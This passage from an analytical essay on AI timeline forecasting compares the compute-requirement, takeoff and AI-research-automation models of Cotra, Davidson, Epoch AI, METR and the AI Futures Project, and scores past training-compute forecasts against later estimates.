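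His independent impression, which includes considerations outside the model, has a median of about 2041 and a somewhat wider spread than the model's. He widened it by judgement to account for uncertainty in the rates, which the model omits. This is better than ignoring that uncertainty, but readers can't tell how much of the added width comes from each input.

Cotra's and Epoch AI's older forecasts also show roughly how much the requirement contributed to the spread of dates at the time. With the compute path fixed, Cotra's 10th percentile date and about the 80th were almost 70 years apart. With the requirement fixed at the median anchor, 95% of Epoch AI's paths crossed it within 21 years. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares Cotra's inputs with those of tournament forecasters, but cautions that the comparison leaves out the requirement distribution, "a very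 important driver of model outputs".

Today the pace matters relatively more. The earlier example with a gap of 5.3 OOM and a combined pace of 1.7 OOM a year varied only the two parts of the pace. Adding the requirement gives:

| Input that varies | Range | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (Barnett's spread of 3 OOM) | Gap of 1.5 to 9.1 OOM | 0.9–5.4 years |
| Algorithmic progress | 0.30 to 1.70 OOM a year | 2.2–5.3 years |
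| Physical compute | 0.60 to 0.78 OOM a year | 3.0–3.3 years |

The ranges for the requirement and for algorithms are 80% intervals, and the range for physical compute is a 90% interval. The requirement still affects the date most and accounts for nearly all of the chance of arrival within two years. But algorithmic progress at the slow end of its range now delays the date almost as much as a requirement at the high end of its range.

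## When the pace depends on how close the milestone is

The requirement and the pace are probably correlated, although the simulations above drew them independently. If the milestone needs fairly little compute, systems that can do part of the work need even less and will probably arrive soon. Revenue from these systems attracts investment, and the systems also help researchers, so the frontier advances faster. If the milestone needs a great deal, AI may stay too weak to pay for itself for years, and disappointed investors may cut their spending.

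Suppose the required compute X is log-uniform from 10^27 to 10^37 FLOP, the frontier starts at 10^27, and the pace is either 1.0 or 0.4 OOM a year with equal probability. The wait in years then depends on which pace goes with which requirement.

| Pace and requirement | 10th percentile | 50th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.4 | 7.1 | 20 |
| Fast pace has a 75% chance in the lower half of the range, 25% in the upper half | 1.2 | 7.1 | 21.7 |
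| Fast pace in the lower half, slow pace in the upper half | 1.0 | 5.0 | 22.5 |
| Slow pace in the lower half, fast pace in the upper half | 2.5 | 7.1 | 10 |

The overall probability of each pace and each requirement is the same in every row, so a forecaster who checked the two distributions separately would notice nothing wrong. In the third row, the frontier crosses the lower half of the range within 5 years but takes at least 12.5 years to reach the upper half, so the milestone can't arrive between 5 and 12.5 years. The last row might describe a world in which governments respond to slow progress with a crash programme.

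The split of the variance given earlier gains a term when the two inputs are dependent:

Var(log T) = Var(log(X − x0)) + Var(log g) − 2·Cov(log(X − x0), log g)

If short distances go with fast paces, the covariance is negative and the spread grows.

However, even a distant milestone eventually comes near, and a constant pace on each path doesn't account for this. If the frontier instead always moves at 0.4 OOM a year until it is within 4 OOM of the requirement, when useful systems appear and the pace rises to 1.0 OOM a year, the 10th percentile is again 1.0 year, but the 90th is only 16.5 years, earlier than in the independent case. Easy milestones are still reached at a faster average pace, but the late tail shrinks because hard milestones now get the speed-up too, only later. Whether dependence makes very late dates more or less likely is therefore determined by the cause of the dependence.

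### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's model calculates the speed-up instead of assuming it. His report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, explains how the model works. Epoch AI programmed a version of it, which it presents in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The model starts from an estimate of the training compute required for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, with a median of about 10^36 FLOP. Davidson's report gives this figure for 2020 algorithms, but the model's published results give it for 2022 algorithms. At his rate of software progress, those two years change the requirement by only about a quarter of an order of magnitude.

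He then estimates how much less compute would be needed for AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. "Readily" means that companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. His best guess for this gap is 4 OOM, which puts the 20% level at 10^32 FLOP, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 OOM plausible. The model interpolates between the two levels.

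There is little evidence about the size of the gap. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests 5 OOM. Comparisons of brain size with IQ suggest about 2 OOM, but they don't account for the possibility that AI will be far better at some tasks than at others. If 20% of tasks need only short-horizon training and the rest need long-horizon training, the gap could exceed 5 OOM.

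Partial automation then speeds up hardware research, software research and the economy as a whole. If AI takes over a share s of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remainder, which multiplies output by 1 ÷ (1 − s). Plentiful AI labour can raise this multiplier further, up to 1 ÷ (1 − s)^3 at Davidson's best guess for how much the remaining tasks limit output. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, and automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8. The model also limits these gains for work that needs machines, and for software research it treats the compute available for experiments as a similar limit.

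In each time step, the model multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run. That determines how many tasks AI can automate, which feeds into the next step in three ways:

- Software improves with cumulative research, at 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research.
- Hardware improves faster in response to research, at about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending.
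- Investment accelerates once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, a point Davidson calls "wake up". The share of the world's chips used for the largest run then roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. Automation also raises economic output, and spending on training rises with it.

With a gap of 4 orders of magnitude and Davidson's other best guesses, going from 20% to 100% takes about 5 years, compared with about 12 if AI contributes nothing to research or the economy.

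The limited supply of chips also makes the pace depend on how much compute is needed. If AI is easy to develop, the largest run will still be using a small share of the world's chips when the frontier reaches the 20% level. A developer can then cross much of the remaining gap by using a larger share. If AI is hard to develop, that share may already be near its cap, so further growth has to wait for new chips.

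The requirement can also depend on the supply of compute. Letting a trained model think longer can make up for a smaller training run. By the time anyone could train a model with 10^36 FLOP, there would be enough chips to run a vast number of copies. Davidson thinks this could lower the training requirement for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. Including this effect brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

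### What the simulations draw and what they calculate

This model calculates the growth of software, hardware and spending, and therefore of effective compute, so the forecaster no longer draws the pace from a distribution. The simulations still draw the requirement, the gap, the returns to research, the strength of bottlenecks and the growth of human investment. In Davidson's analysis, the requirement matters most for takeoff speed, followed by the gap.

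Davidson ran 10,000 simulations and correlated some of the sampled inputs. Low requirements tended to come with small gaps and with fast growth in investment, because spending would start from a lower base. He thinks he set these correlations too high, which exaggerates the extremes.

He also redrew the other inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This makes even initially independent inputs depend on each other. If full automation needed 10^30 FLOP and the gap were 6 OOM, a run of 10^24 FLOP would already have automated a fifth of all cognitive work. Since that hadn't happened, a low requirement ruled out a wide gap. Redrawing reduced the median gap from 4 OOM to 3.3.

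| Percentile | Full automation, median requirement about 10^36 | Full automation, median requirement about 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

With the higher requirement, 89% of simulations reached full automation before 2100. The median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude brought the median date forward by less than ten years but the 80th-percentile date forward by 26 years.

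Davidson also compared his best-guess dates with those of Cotra's model, which has no such feedback.

| Requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Gap | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 OOM | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 OOM | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 OOM | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement by six orders of magnitude delays the milestone by 19 years in Cotra's model but only 12 in Davidson's, as in the example where the pace rises near the milestone. Part of the difference arises because Davidson gives harder requirements wider gaps. For a fixed requirement, a wider gap makes full automation arrive sooner because helpful systems appear earlier. Davidson reports in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by about three years.

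The model represents investors' behavior poorly. Davidson calls his assumptions about investment before and after "wake up" hacky and says the model leaves out investors' incentives. It therefore captures acceleration from success much better than the cuts that might follow disappointment. It also omits the time needed to deploy AI, move researchers to new work and collect data, most of which would delay the milestone.

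### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, focuses on one of these feedbacks, the automation of software research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) first predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. It then predicts when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. Finally, it simulates how fast AI improves once humans are no longer needed for the research.

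AI Futures Project originally based the requirement for the Automated Coder on METR's time horizons. The group extrapolated how the horizon grows with effective compute and guessed which horizon would be long enough. This method uses measurements of actual systems instead of analogies with the brain, but someone still has to choose where on the trend the milestone lies. In August 2026, the group added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. It now gives the coding measure the most weight, because the speed-up that corresponds to an Automated Coder is easier to estimate than the horizon.

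Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August he was somewhat more confident, because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is fairly weak evidence, since he guessed the inputs to all three methods and they all rely on the same model of compute and software.

Training compute matters less in this model than in Cotra's or Davidson's, because software contributes most of the progress in most simulations. The group also projects compute growth in advance, so AI can speed up software progress in the model but can't make the compute supply grow faster by raising revenue or designing better hardware.

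Compute still matters a great deal, because researchers need it for experiments. In a version of the model with Kokotajlo's parameters, stopping the growth of training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delays the Automated Coder from 2030 to 2039, but stopping it at the start of 2029 delays the milestone by only about a year. The effect builds slowly because a company that stops adding chips keeps those it has.

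The group also had to choose how the date of the milestone relates to the speed of what follows. One measure of that speed is whether better research taste alone would make AI's speed-up of research double in less and less time. Each doubling takes less than about 70% as long as the one before in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where a highly capable coder arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that an earlier milestone should mean faster progress afterward. If AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have far more compute by then, which could make the final stage extremely fast.

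### Takeoff with ten times less compute

The usual formula for effective compute multiplies all the training compute used so far by the latest software efficiency, which works badly when compute is suddenly cut. Dividing the compute total by ten to represent a tenfold cut overstates the slowdown, because capability then falls tenfold overnight even though the company still has its best model. Leaving the total alone understates the slowdown, because the formula then applies each new algorithm's efficiency gain to all past training, including training done years before anyone invented the algorithm.

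A modified version of the AI Futures Model applies software improvements only to new training. Write E for effective compute, S for software efficiency and P for the FLOP that go into training each year. Then

dE/dt = S × P

and E grows at the rate S·P ÷ E. Cutting P tenfold immediately cuts that rate tenfold. Software keeps improving while E grows slowly, so the rate recovers until effective compute grows as fast as software.

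The recovery is incomplete, because the company also has less compute for experiments. If research effort falls by a factor r, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find, takeoff eventually slows by a factor of

N = (r × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

compared with a company that keeps its compute but stops adding to it. If r is 2.5 and β is 1, N is 5. With β at zero, the slowdown is only 2.5. With a very large β it approaches 10, because the company can't find enough better software to make up for the missing hardware.

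The median simulation gives a slowdown by a factor of about 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. A cut two years before the Automated Coder slows progress by a factor of about 5. The estimate treats training as one continuous run. Developers sometimes have to restart training, which would hurt a company more if it had little compute, so the true slowdown may be somewhat larger. In either case, software research by AI systems makes up for only a small part of the lost compute.

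### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

The feedback affects dates in the next few years only if it has begun or will begin soon. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns coding, and the estimates differ widely.

Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's public coding tool. It used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, these estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different, and a change that would have taken a long time isn't necessarily valuable.

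AI Futures Project cites an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their work had a geometric mean of 4x. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought its own result was too low, because people who found AI most useful were less likely to join a study that might stop them from using it. Surveys probably overstate the speed-up, since an earlier METR study found that people overestimated how much AI had helped them. Another researcher privately estimated a speed-up of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole.

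A faster coder doesn't make research faster in the same proportion. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) represents this with

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, C is compute, and α and ζ describe how much research gains from more labour and more compute. METR assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which makes labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive. Its ranges for the other inputs imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so doubling the productivity of labour speeds up software progress by only 7% to 27%. Even a fourfold gain in productivity would add no more than 62%, and a 1.04-fold gain, the lowest METR measured, would add about 1%.

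Effects of this size are hard to detect in the historical record because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 0.3 to 1.7 OOM a year. The measured rate also includes any existing speed-up, so adding that speed-up to the rate counts it twice. The forecast depends on how fast the speed-up is growing.

The AI Futures Project extrapolates the speed-up by subtracting 1 from it and assuming that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's medians are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from Anthropic's figure of 4 takes 13 months, and starting from 1.04 takes 45 months.

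Most of the disagreement about present productivity therefore shifts the forecast by about two and a half years. The larger uncertainty is probably whether steady doubling will continue. The 5-month doubling time is based largely on employee surveys and other researchers' opinions, and the easiest parts of coding may have been automated first. If each doubling took ten months instead, the 21 months would become 42.

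### Feedback or fewer assumptions

In its account of the Direct Approach, Epoch AI warns that purely extrapolative models could give wider distributions than models with feedback and can overstate the chance of especially long timelines, though it doesn't evaluate the difference in detail. Davidson's comparison supports the warning, since his date is 12 years earlier than Cotra's for the highest requirement but only 5 years earlier for the lowest. (His report lists the first difference as 8 years, which doesn't match its own dates.) He argues that the world would avoid full automation by 2060 only if the requirement were very high and there were no AI good enough to set off rapid investment and research until about 2040.

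The probabilities for 2100 are weaker support. Davidson's 89% is well above Cotra's almost 80%, but he also reduced the probability that the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor from 10% to 4%. That change could account for up to six percentage points of the difference, though he also raised the rest of the requirement distribution by one order of magnitude, which lowers the probability of reaching the milestone by 2100. A tenth of his simulations still don't reach it by then. Feedback can't help much when even the first useful systems are very far off.

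Including feedback makes the forecast depend on quantities nobody has measured well. METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and finds that one of them, which controls whether successive doublings of time horizon get easier, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year difference is larger than the one between Cotra's dates for requirements of 10^33 and 10^39 FLOP.

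The forecast also depends on the structure of the model. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, the date for a superhuman coder with parameters set to their medians moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Two of the five years were added because, in the new model, early automation speeds up research less. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug that exaggerated the help from early systems. Including compute for experiments added another year. The group says these improvements changed its views more than new evidence had.

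METR's version has only eight parameters, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. It leaves out time horizons and research taste, and it assumes that AI never automates the last fraction of the work. Its results depend mainly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how readily better AI leads to more automation. The 2032 median suggests that much of the detail in the larger model isn't needed to get a date in the early 2030s. But METR took many of its inputs from other forecasting models and from asking people informally, so the two results aren't independent. The model also can't be tested properly on earlier data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

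The argument for including some feedback seems strong, especially when the requirement is far away and a fixed pace would have to hold for decades, but the argument for using 33 parameters is weaker. A forecaster can keep an extrapolative model and add one parameter for how much the pace rises as the frontier approaches the requirement, then report the dates for several values of that parameter, including zero.

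## How earlier forecasts of training compute have fared

Anyone can score a forecast of the pace within a year or two by comparing it with the training runs developers have since carried out. A requirement distribution is much harder to score, because the only evidence is whether the milestone has arrived by the time the largest training runs have passed part of the range. If it hasn't, that is weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster put 10% of the probability in the range now passed and another put 25% there. The first gave the milestone a 90% chance of not having arrived yet and the second gave it 75%, so its absence favours the first by a factor of only 1.2. Forecasters have therefore learned little about the requirement since 2020, though they have learned a good deal about the pace.

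### Epoch AI's projection for 2025

In 2022, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would take a median of 10^25.90 FLOP, with an interval from 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. Grok 4 took about 10^26.70. The median was too low by 0.80 orders of magnitude, a factor of six, and even the upper bound was too low by 0.56 orders of magnitude. Errors in the estimate for Grok 4 can't explain the miss, because even at the lowest utilisation typical of large runs, its chips would have performed 2.6×10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the upper bound.

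Epoch AI doesn't state the level from which its simulated paths start, but a rough estimate is 10^24.1 FLOP in mid-2022. This assumes that the 2025 figure refers to the middle of the year, and projects back from it at 0.6 OOM a year (the six-month doubling that Epoch AI assumed for the near term). The table compares the line with this starting point and growth rate to large models released since mid-2022.

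| Model | Released | Estimate (log10 FLOP) | Projection for that date | Gap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 25.7 | 25.0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 26.7 | 25.9 | 0.8 |

The gap had reached its present size by March 2023 and has not clearly grown since. Frontier training compute grew by 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) in the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4. That is 0.60 OOM a year, the rate Epoch AI had assumed, so the forecast was too low because of its level of compute rather than its growth rate, which was about right. Measured from PaLM instead, growth was 0.71 OOM a year, but PaLM was rather small for its date, which raises the measured rate.

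Part of the error in the level comes from the delay between training and release. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, dates GPT-4's training to mid-2022 (Dean, 2025), but outsiders had no estimate of its size until the following year. Knowing its size sooner wouldn't have guaranteed a better forecast, because adding three years of growth at 0.6 OOM per year to GPT-4's 10^25.3 FLOP gives 10^27.1 FLOP for mid-2025, which is 0.4 OOM too high.

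The rest probably comes from Epoch AI fitting its growth rate to all the milestone models in its dataset but presenting the result as the compute of the largest model. The simulation varied the growth rates and the date of the slowdown but left out the scatter of individual runs around the trend. If that scatter has a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, including it raises the upper bound from 10^26.14 to about 10^26.5, still short of Grok 4. But the largest model is the highest of several runs. If there are ten comparable runs, the highest will on average be about 0.46 OOM above the trend, which moves the median to 10^26.4 and the upper bound to about 10^26.8, so Grok 4 falls inside the interval.

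The projection for 2030 may still prove accurate. Frontier training compute would reach its median of 10^28.67 FLOP by growing 0.39 OOM a year from Grok 4's level. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing at almost exactly that rate. If chip supply determines how fast training compute grows from now on, the projection will be roughly right for 2030 because it started too low but also slowed too little, and the two errors cancelled.

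### Cotra's billion-dollar run

Cotra's template started with a $1 billion training run in 2025. That figure and her assumption about the price of compute can be checked against Grok 4.

| | Cotra's figure for 2025 | Grok 4 | Difference (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | $1 billion | $490 million | −0.31 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4×10^17 | 10^18 | +0.41 |
| Training compute | 4×10^26 | 5×10^26 | +0.10 |

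Cotra's forecast, made five years ahead, came within 25% of the compute used in the largest known training run. That is impressive, though partly luck, since she overestimated spending by a factor of two and underestimated compute per dollar by slightly more, and the errors nearly cancelled. Her figures are in 2020 dollars, so adjusting for inflation makes both errors a little larger but leaves the total compute unchanged. She had also given $300 million as a conservative figure for the cost, and by 2022 she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was somewhat less likely than before.

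Whether anyone has spent $1 billion on a training run depends on what counts as its cost. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the cluster that trained Grok 3 cost $4 billion to buy. A run uses such a cluster for only a few months of its working life, so only part of that price counts toward the run's cost. Including experiments and abandoned attempts would raise the cost, probably to well over $1 billion at OpenAI. Cotra meant the final run alone, and the largest known final run cost about half of what she assumed.

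Epoch AI's Direct Approach forecast spending more accurately, though over a much shorter period. It started from $61 million in 2023. Growth of 196% a year, the middle of its later interval for the growth rate, gives $534 million for 2025. The 62.7% rate still in its appendix would have given only $161 million.

Cotra expected slower growth after 2025. She projected that higher spending and cheaper hardware would together add 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, which would bring the largest run to about 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026. Extending the trend of fivefold growth a year from Grok 4 gives about 5×10^27 FLOP. The largest known run is below both figures, so public estimates can't yet show which is closer.

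Cotra's largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten describes a report card that John Crox compiled in 2025, using Epoch AI's data, on Davidson's successor to her model. Effective compute grew about 3.6-fold a year in both models but 10.7-fold in Crox's figures. Algorithmic efficiency had tripled each year instead of rising by about 30%, as in the models, which accounts for about three-quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from longer training runs, which both models left out.

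When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, the date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030. Only the growth rates changed, so the new date doesn't show that the compute requirement is right, which couldn't be tested with Crox's data. The threefold figure for algorithms is also uncertain.

### The compute forecast in AI 2027

In April 2025, Dean forecast that a leading company would finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in May 2025, one of 4×10^27 in February 2026 and one of 2×10^28 in March 2027. That is growth of 0.71 OOM a year, almost exactly the historical pace. But the forecast was high from the start. Grok 3, the largest known model in May 2025, had used less than half the compute forecast for that month, and no known run has come near the 4×10^27 FLOP forecast for February 2026.

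Dean calculated the compute for each run by multiplying the world's stock of AI chips by the leading company's share, the share of its chips used for training, and the length of the run. Most of these inputs can be compared with later estimates.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | About 16 million |
| Growth of that stock during 2025 | 2.1× | About 3× |
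| OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | About 1.6 million | About 1.7 million |
| Leading company's compute costs in 2026 | $40 billion | Anthropic: close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter |
| Largest run by February 2026 | 4×10^27 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP (largest known) |

The forecast for OpenAI applies Dean's growth rate of 3.4 times a year to his estimate of 460,000 chips at the end of 2024. His forecast for the world's chips was close because two errors cancelled, as they did in Cotra's. His estimate for the end of 2024 was too high, judging by Epoch AI's later estimate, and his growth rate for 2025 was too low.

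Chip supply and spending have grown roughly as Dean expected, but no training run of the size he forecast has been publicly reported. The forecast probably went wrong in the share of chips it assigned to a single run. Dean assumed that the leading company would use 40% of its compute for training, and his estimate for the second run assumes that all of that goes to one model for eight months. Lowering the share to 5% would reduce the estimate from 4×10^27 FLOP to 5×10^26, which would explain the entire gap. A share that low is plausible, because the final run of GPT-4.5 seems to have used less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute for the year, and research compute excludes the chips that served users.

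AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that compute growth was mostly on pace with the group's own scenario, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, but it stressed that it was extremely uncertain.

Physical evidence counts against the training run that Dean forecast would end in March 2027. His inputs imply that it would use about 1.9 million H100-equivalents for almost a year. Colossus 2, the largest site that Epoch AI lists, has 1.5 million, so a developer would have had to link several large sites from spring 2026 onwards. That isn't impossible, but a run on that scale would be hard to hide from people who track data centres by satellite.

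### How many models will pass a threshold

Some laws apply to every model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and a US export-control framework used 10^26. Most models covered by such a rule will be smaller than the largest one, so predicting how many it will cover requires forecasting more than the largest model's compute.

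Researchers published two detailed forecasts of these numbers in spring 2025, about a month apart. The authors of the earlier one began with the compute used to train all models in a year. They assumed that this total would grow 4.1 times a year, with normally distributed noise of 0.5 added to the factor. They then assigned a share of the total to the largest run and divided compute among models of different sizes. For any range of sizes,

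number of models = total compute × share going to that range ÷ average size in the range

Suppose all training in a year takes 5×10^27 FLOP and a tenth of it goes to models that average 3×10^25 FLOP each. That is enough for about 17 models, but it would be enough for fewer than two if they averaged 3×10^26. The number of models therefore depends heavily on how developers divide their compute.

The forecast for the end of 2028 was 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26 (both 90% intervals). Each year adds more models than the one before, because the thresholds are fixed while the largest training runs keep growing. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would capture 14 to 16 models a year.

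The number of models within one OOM of the largest stays steady because total training compute cancels out of the formula. The number changes only if developers divide their compute differently. For example, if the largest run takes a fifth of all training compute, models within one OOM of it take four-fifths, and those models use on average 0.3 times as much compute as the largest, there are 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3), or about 13, of them.

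The paper tests its method on the years 2020 to 2023, which provide little evidence about either threshold because GPT-4, the first model above 10^25 FLOP, came out in March 2023. The noise in the growth rate also seems too small. If 0.5 is a standard deviation, 90% of draws fall between 3.3 and 4.9 times a year, a range that almost excludes the slowdown a chip shortage could cause.

The later forecast, by Epoch AI, starts from the largest run instead of the total. The size of that run depends on the purchase price of the cluster, the computing speed per dollar and the length of training. The number and sizes of models depend on how many notable models are released each year, how many use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical distribution of sizes below the frontier. Epoch AI varied three of these six inputs to make three scenarios.

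| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI originally put the price of the largest cluster at roughly $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. It lowered these investment figures after adding up the power that all the projected training runs would need and finding the totals for 2030 unreasonable. Such a problem can be easy to miss when forecasting only the largest run, because in the median scenario all training together takes about five times as much compute as the largest run.

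The number of models above 10^26 FLOP turned out to depend less on investment than on the distribution of model sizes and the total number of models. The frontier will probably be far above that level by 2030, so the count will depend on how many fairly ordinary models pass it. Using the size distribution from an unusual year can change the count by up to a factor of two. Hardware and the length of training runs hardly affect it.

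Interpolating between the median scenario's figures for 2028 and 2030 gives roughly 140 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, near the top of the earlier forecast's range. The two forecasts are therefore compatible, though the later one is higher.

Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Extrapolations from data up to 2022 missed the number of new models in 2024 by an average of five across four compute thresholds, and extrapolations from data up to 2019 missed it by 8.5. Epoch AI finds this reassuring, but it is less reassuring for the highest thresholds, because an error of five is large when only a few dozen models have ever passed 10^25 FLOP. The test extrapolated training compute directly, so it was not a test of the forecasts of investment, hardware and run length.

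### The count so far

Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list that ends around mid-2025. Developers had added about 14 such models a year since GPT-4, and would have to add between 20 and 78 a year to reach the earlier forecast's range by the end of 2028.

Even this count rests on many judgements. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Eight models have no figure, and Epoch AI includes them because of how well they perform and how many chips their developers have. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4×10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI counts the model anyway because it assumes that the model took at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI can't rule out that they are above it.

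Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Adding Grok 4 makes three. Epoch AI's median scenario projected about 10 such models by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. If all 19 closed systems without an estimate in Costa's audit had passed 10^26 FLOP, the total would be 22. It could be higher, because his sample isn't a complete list. But Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, so it is unlikely that nearly all 19 systems passed. The true number is probably closer to the conservative scenario's 10 than to the aggressive scenario's 80.

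Although the known models are behind the median, spending seems to be well ahead of the conservative scenario, the same combination as in Dean's forecast. The scenario has the price of the largest cluster levelling off at $30 billion by 2030, yet Epoch AI already puts the capital cost of New Carlisle, an Amazon data centre that Anthropic uses, at $35 billion. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the scenario counts only computing equipment.

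A regulator could also count more models than Epoch AI does for the same set of training runs. Epoch AI counts a base model and everything later built on it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 count once, but guidelines for the EU AI Act treat a modified model as distinct if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. As reinforcement learning uses more compute, more modifications will exceed that threshold. Epoch AI's projection also covers only notable models, and the total number of models two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier could be four or more times as large.

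### What undisclosed compute hides

The largest known training run is a lower limit on the largest actual run. It can show that a forecast was too low, as Grok 3 and Grok 4 did for the 2022 projection, but not that one was too high. A forecaster who revises only after a confirmed miss will therefore always revise upwards. Physical limits, such as the size of the largest data centres, are the best available check on forecasts that are too high, though they rule out only the most extreme ones.

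Undisclosed compute also affects forecasting questions with formal rules. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. It will resolve the question using Epoch AI's dataset or estimates from other research organisations, and the model must be published by 31 May 2027. The question could resolve as no even if a developer finishes such a run in April, because the model might not be released until July or might be released without enough detail for an estimate. A forecaster who gives it 30% may therefore think a run of that size is unlikely, or may expect one but doubt that it will be documented in time.

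Benchmark scores can fill some of the gaps in compute data, but the resulting estimates are too imprecise for models near a threshold. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. An error of that size matters little for a model ten times above a threshold, but it could change whether Claude 3 Opus, at an estimated 1.6×10^25 FLOP, is judged to exceed the EU's threshold.

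### What to revise after a miss

When a projection misses, the forecaster can shift its level, change its growth rate or widen its interval. The choice may make little difference to the forecast for next year but a large difference to forecasts for later years. The 2022 projection was 0.8 orders of magnitude too low after three years, and its revised median for 2030 would be as follows.

| Revision | Median for 2030 (FLOP) |
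|---|---|
| Widen the interval and leave the median alone | 10^28.7 |
| Raise the level by 0.8 OOM | 10^29.5 |
| Raise the pace by 0.27 OOM a year from 2022 | 10^30.8 |

A single miss is consistent with all three, so the forecaster has to look at how the gap developed:

gap after t years = error in level + error in pace × t + scatter

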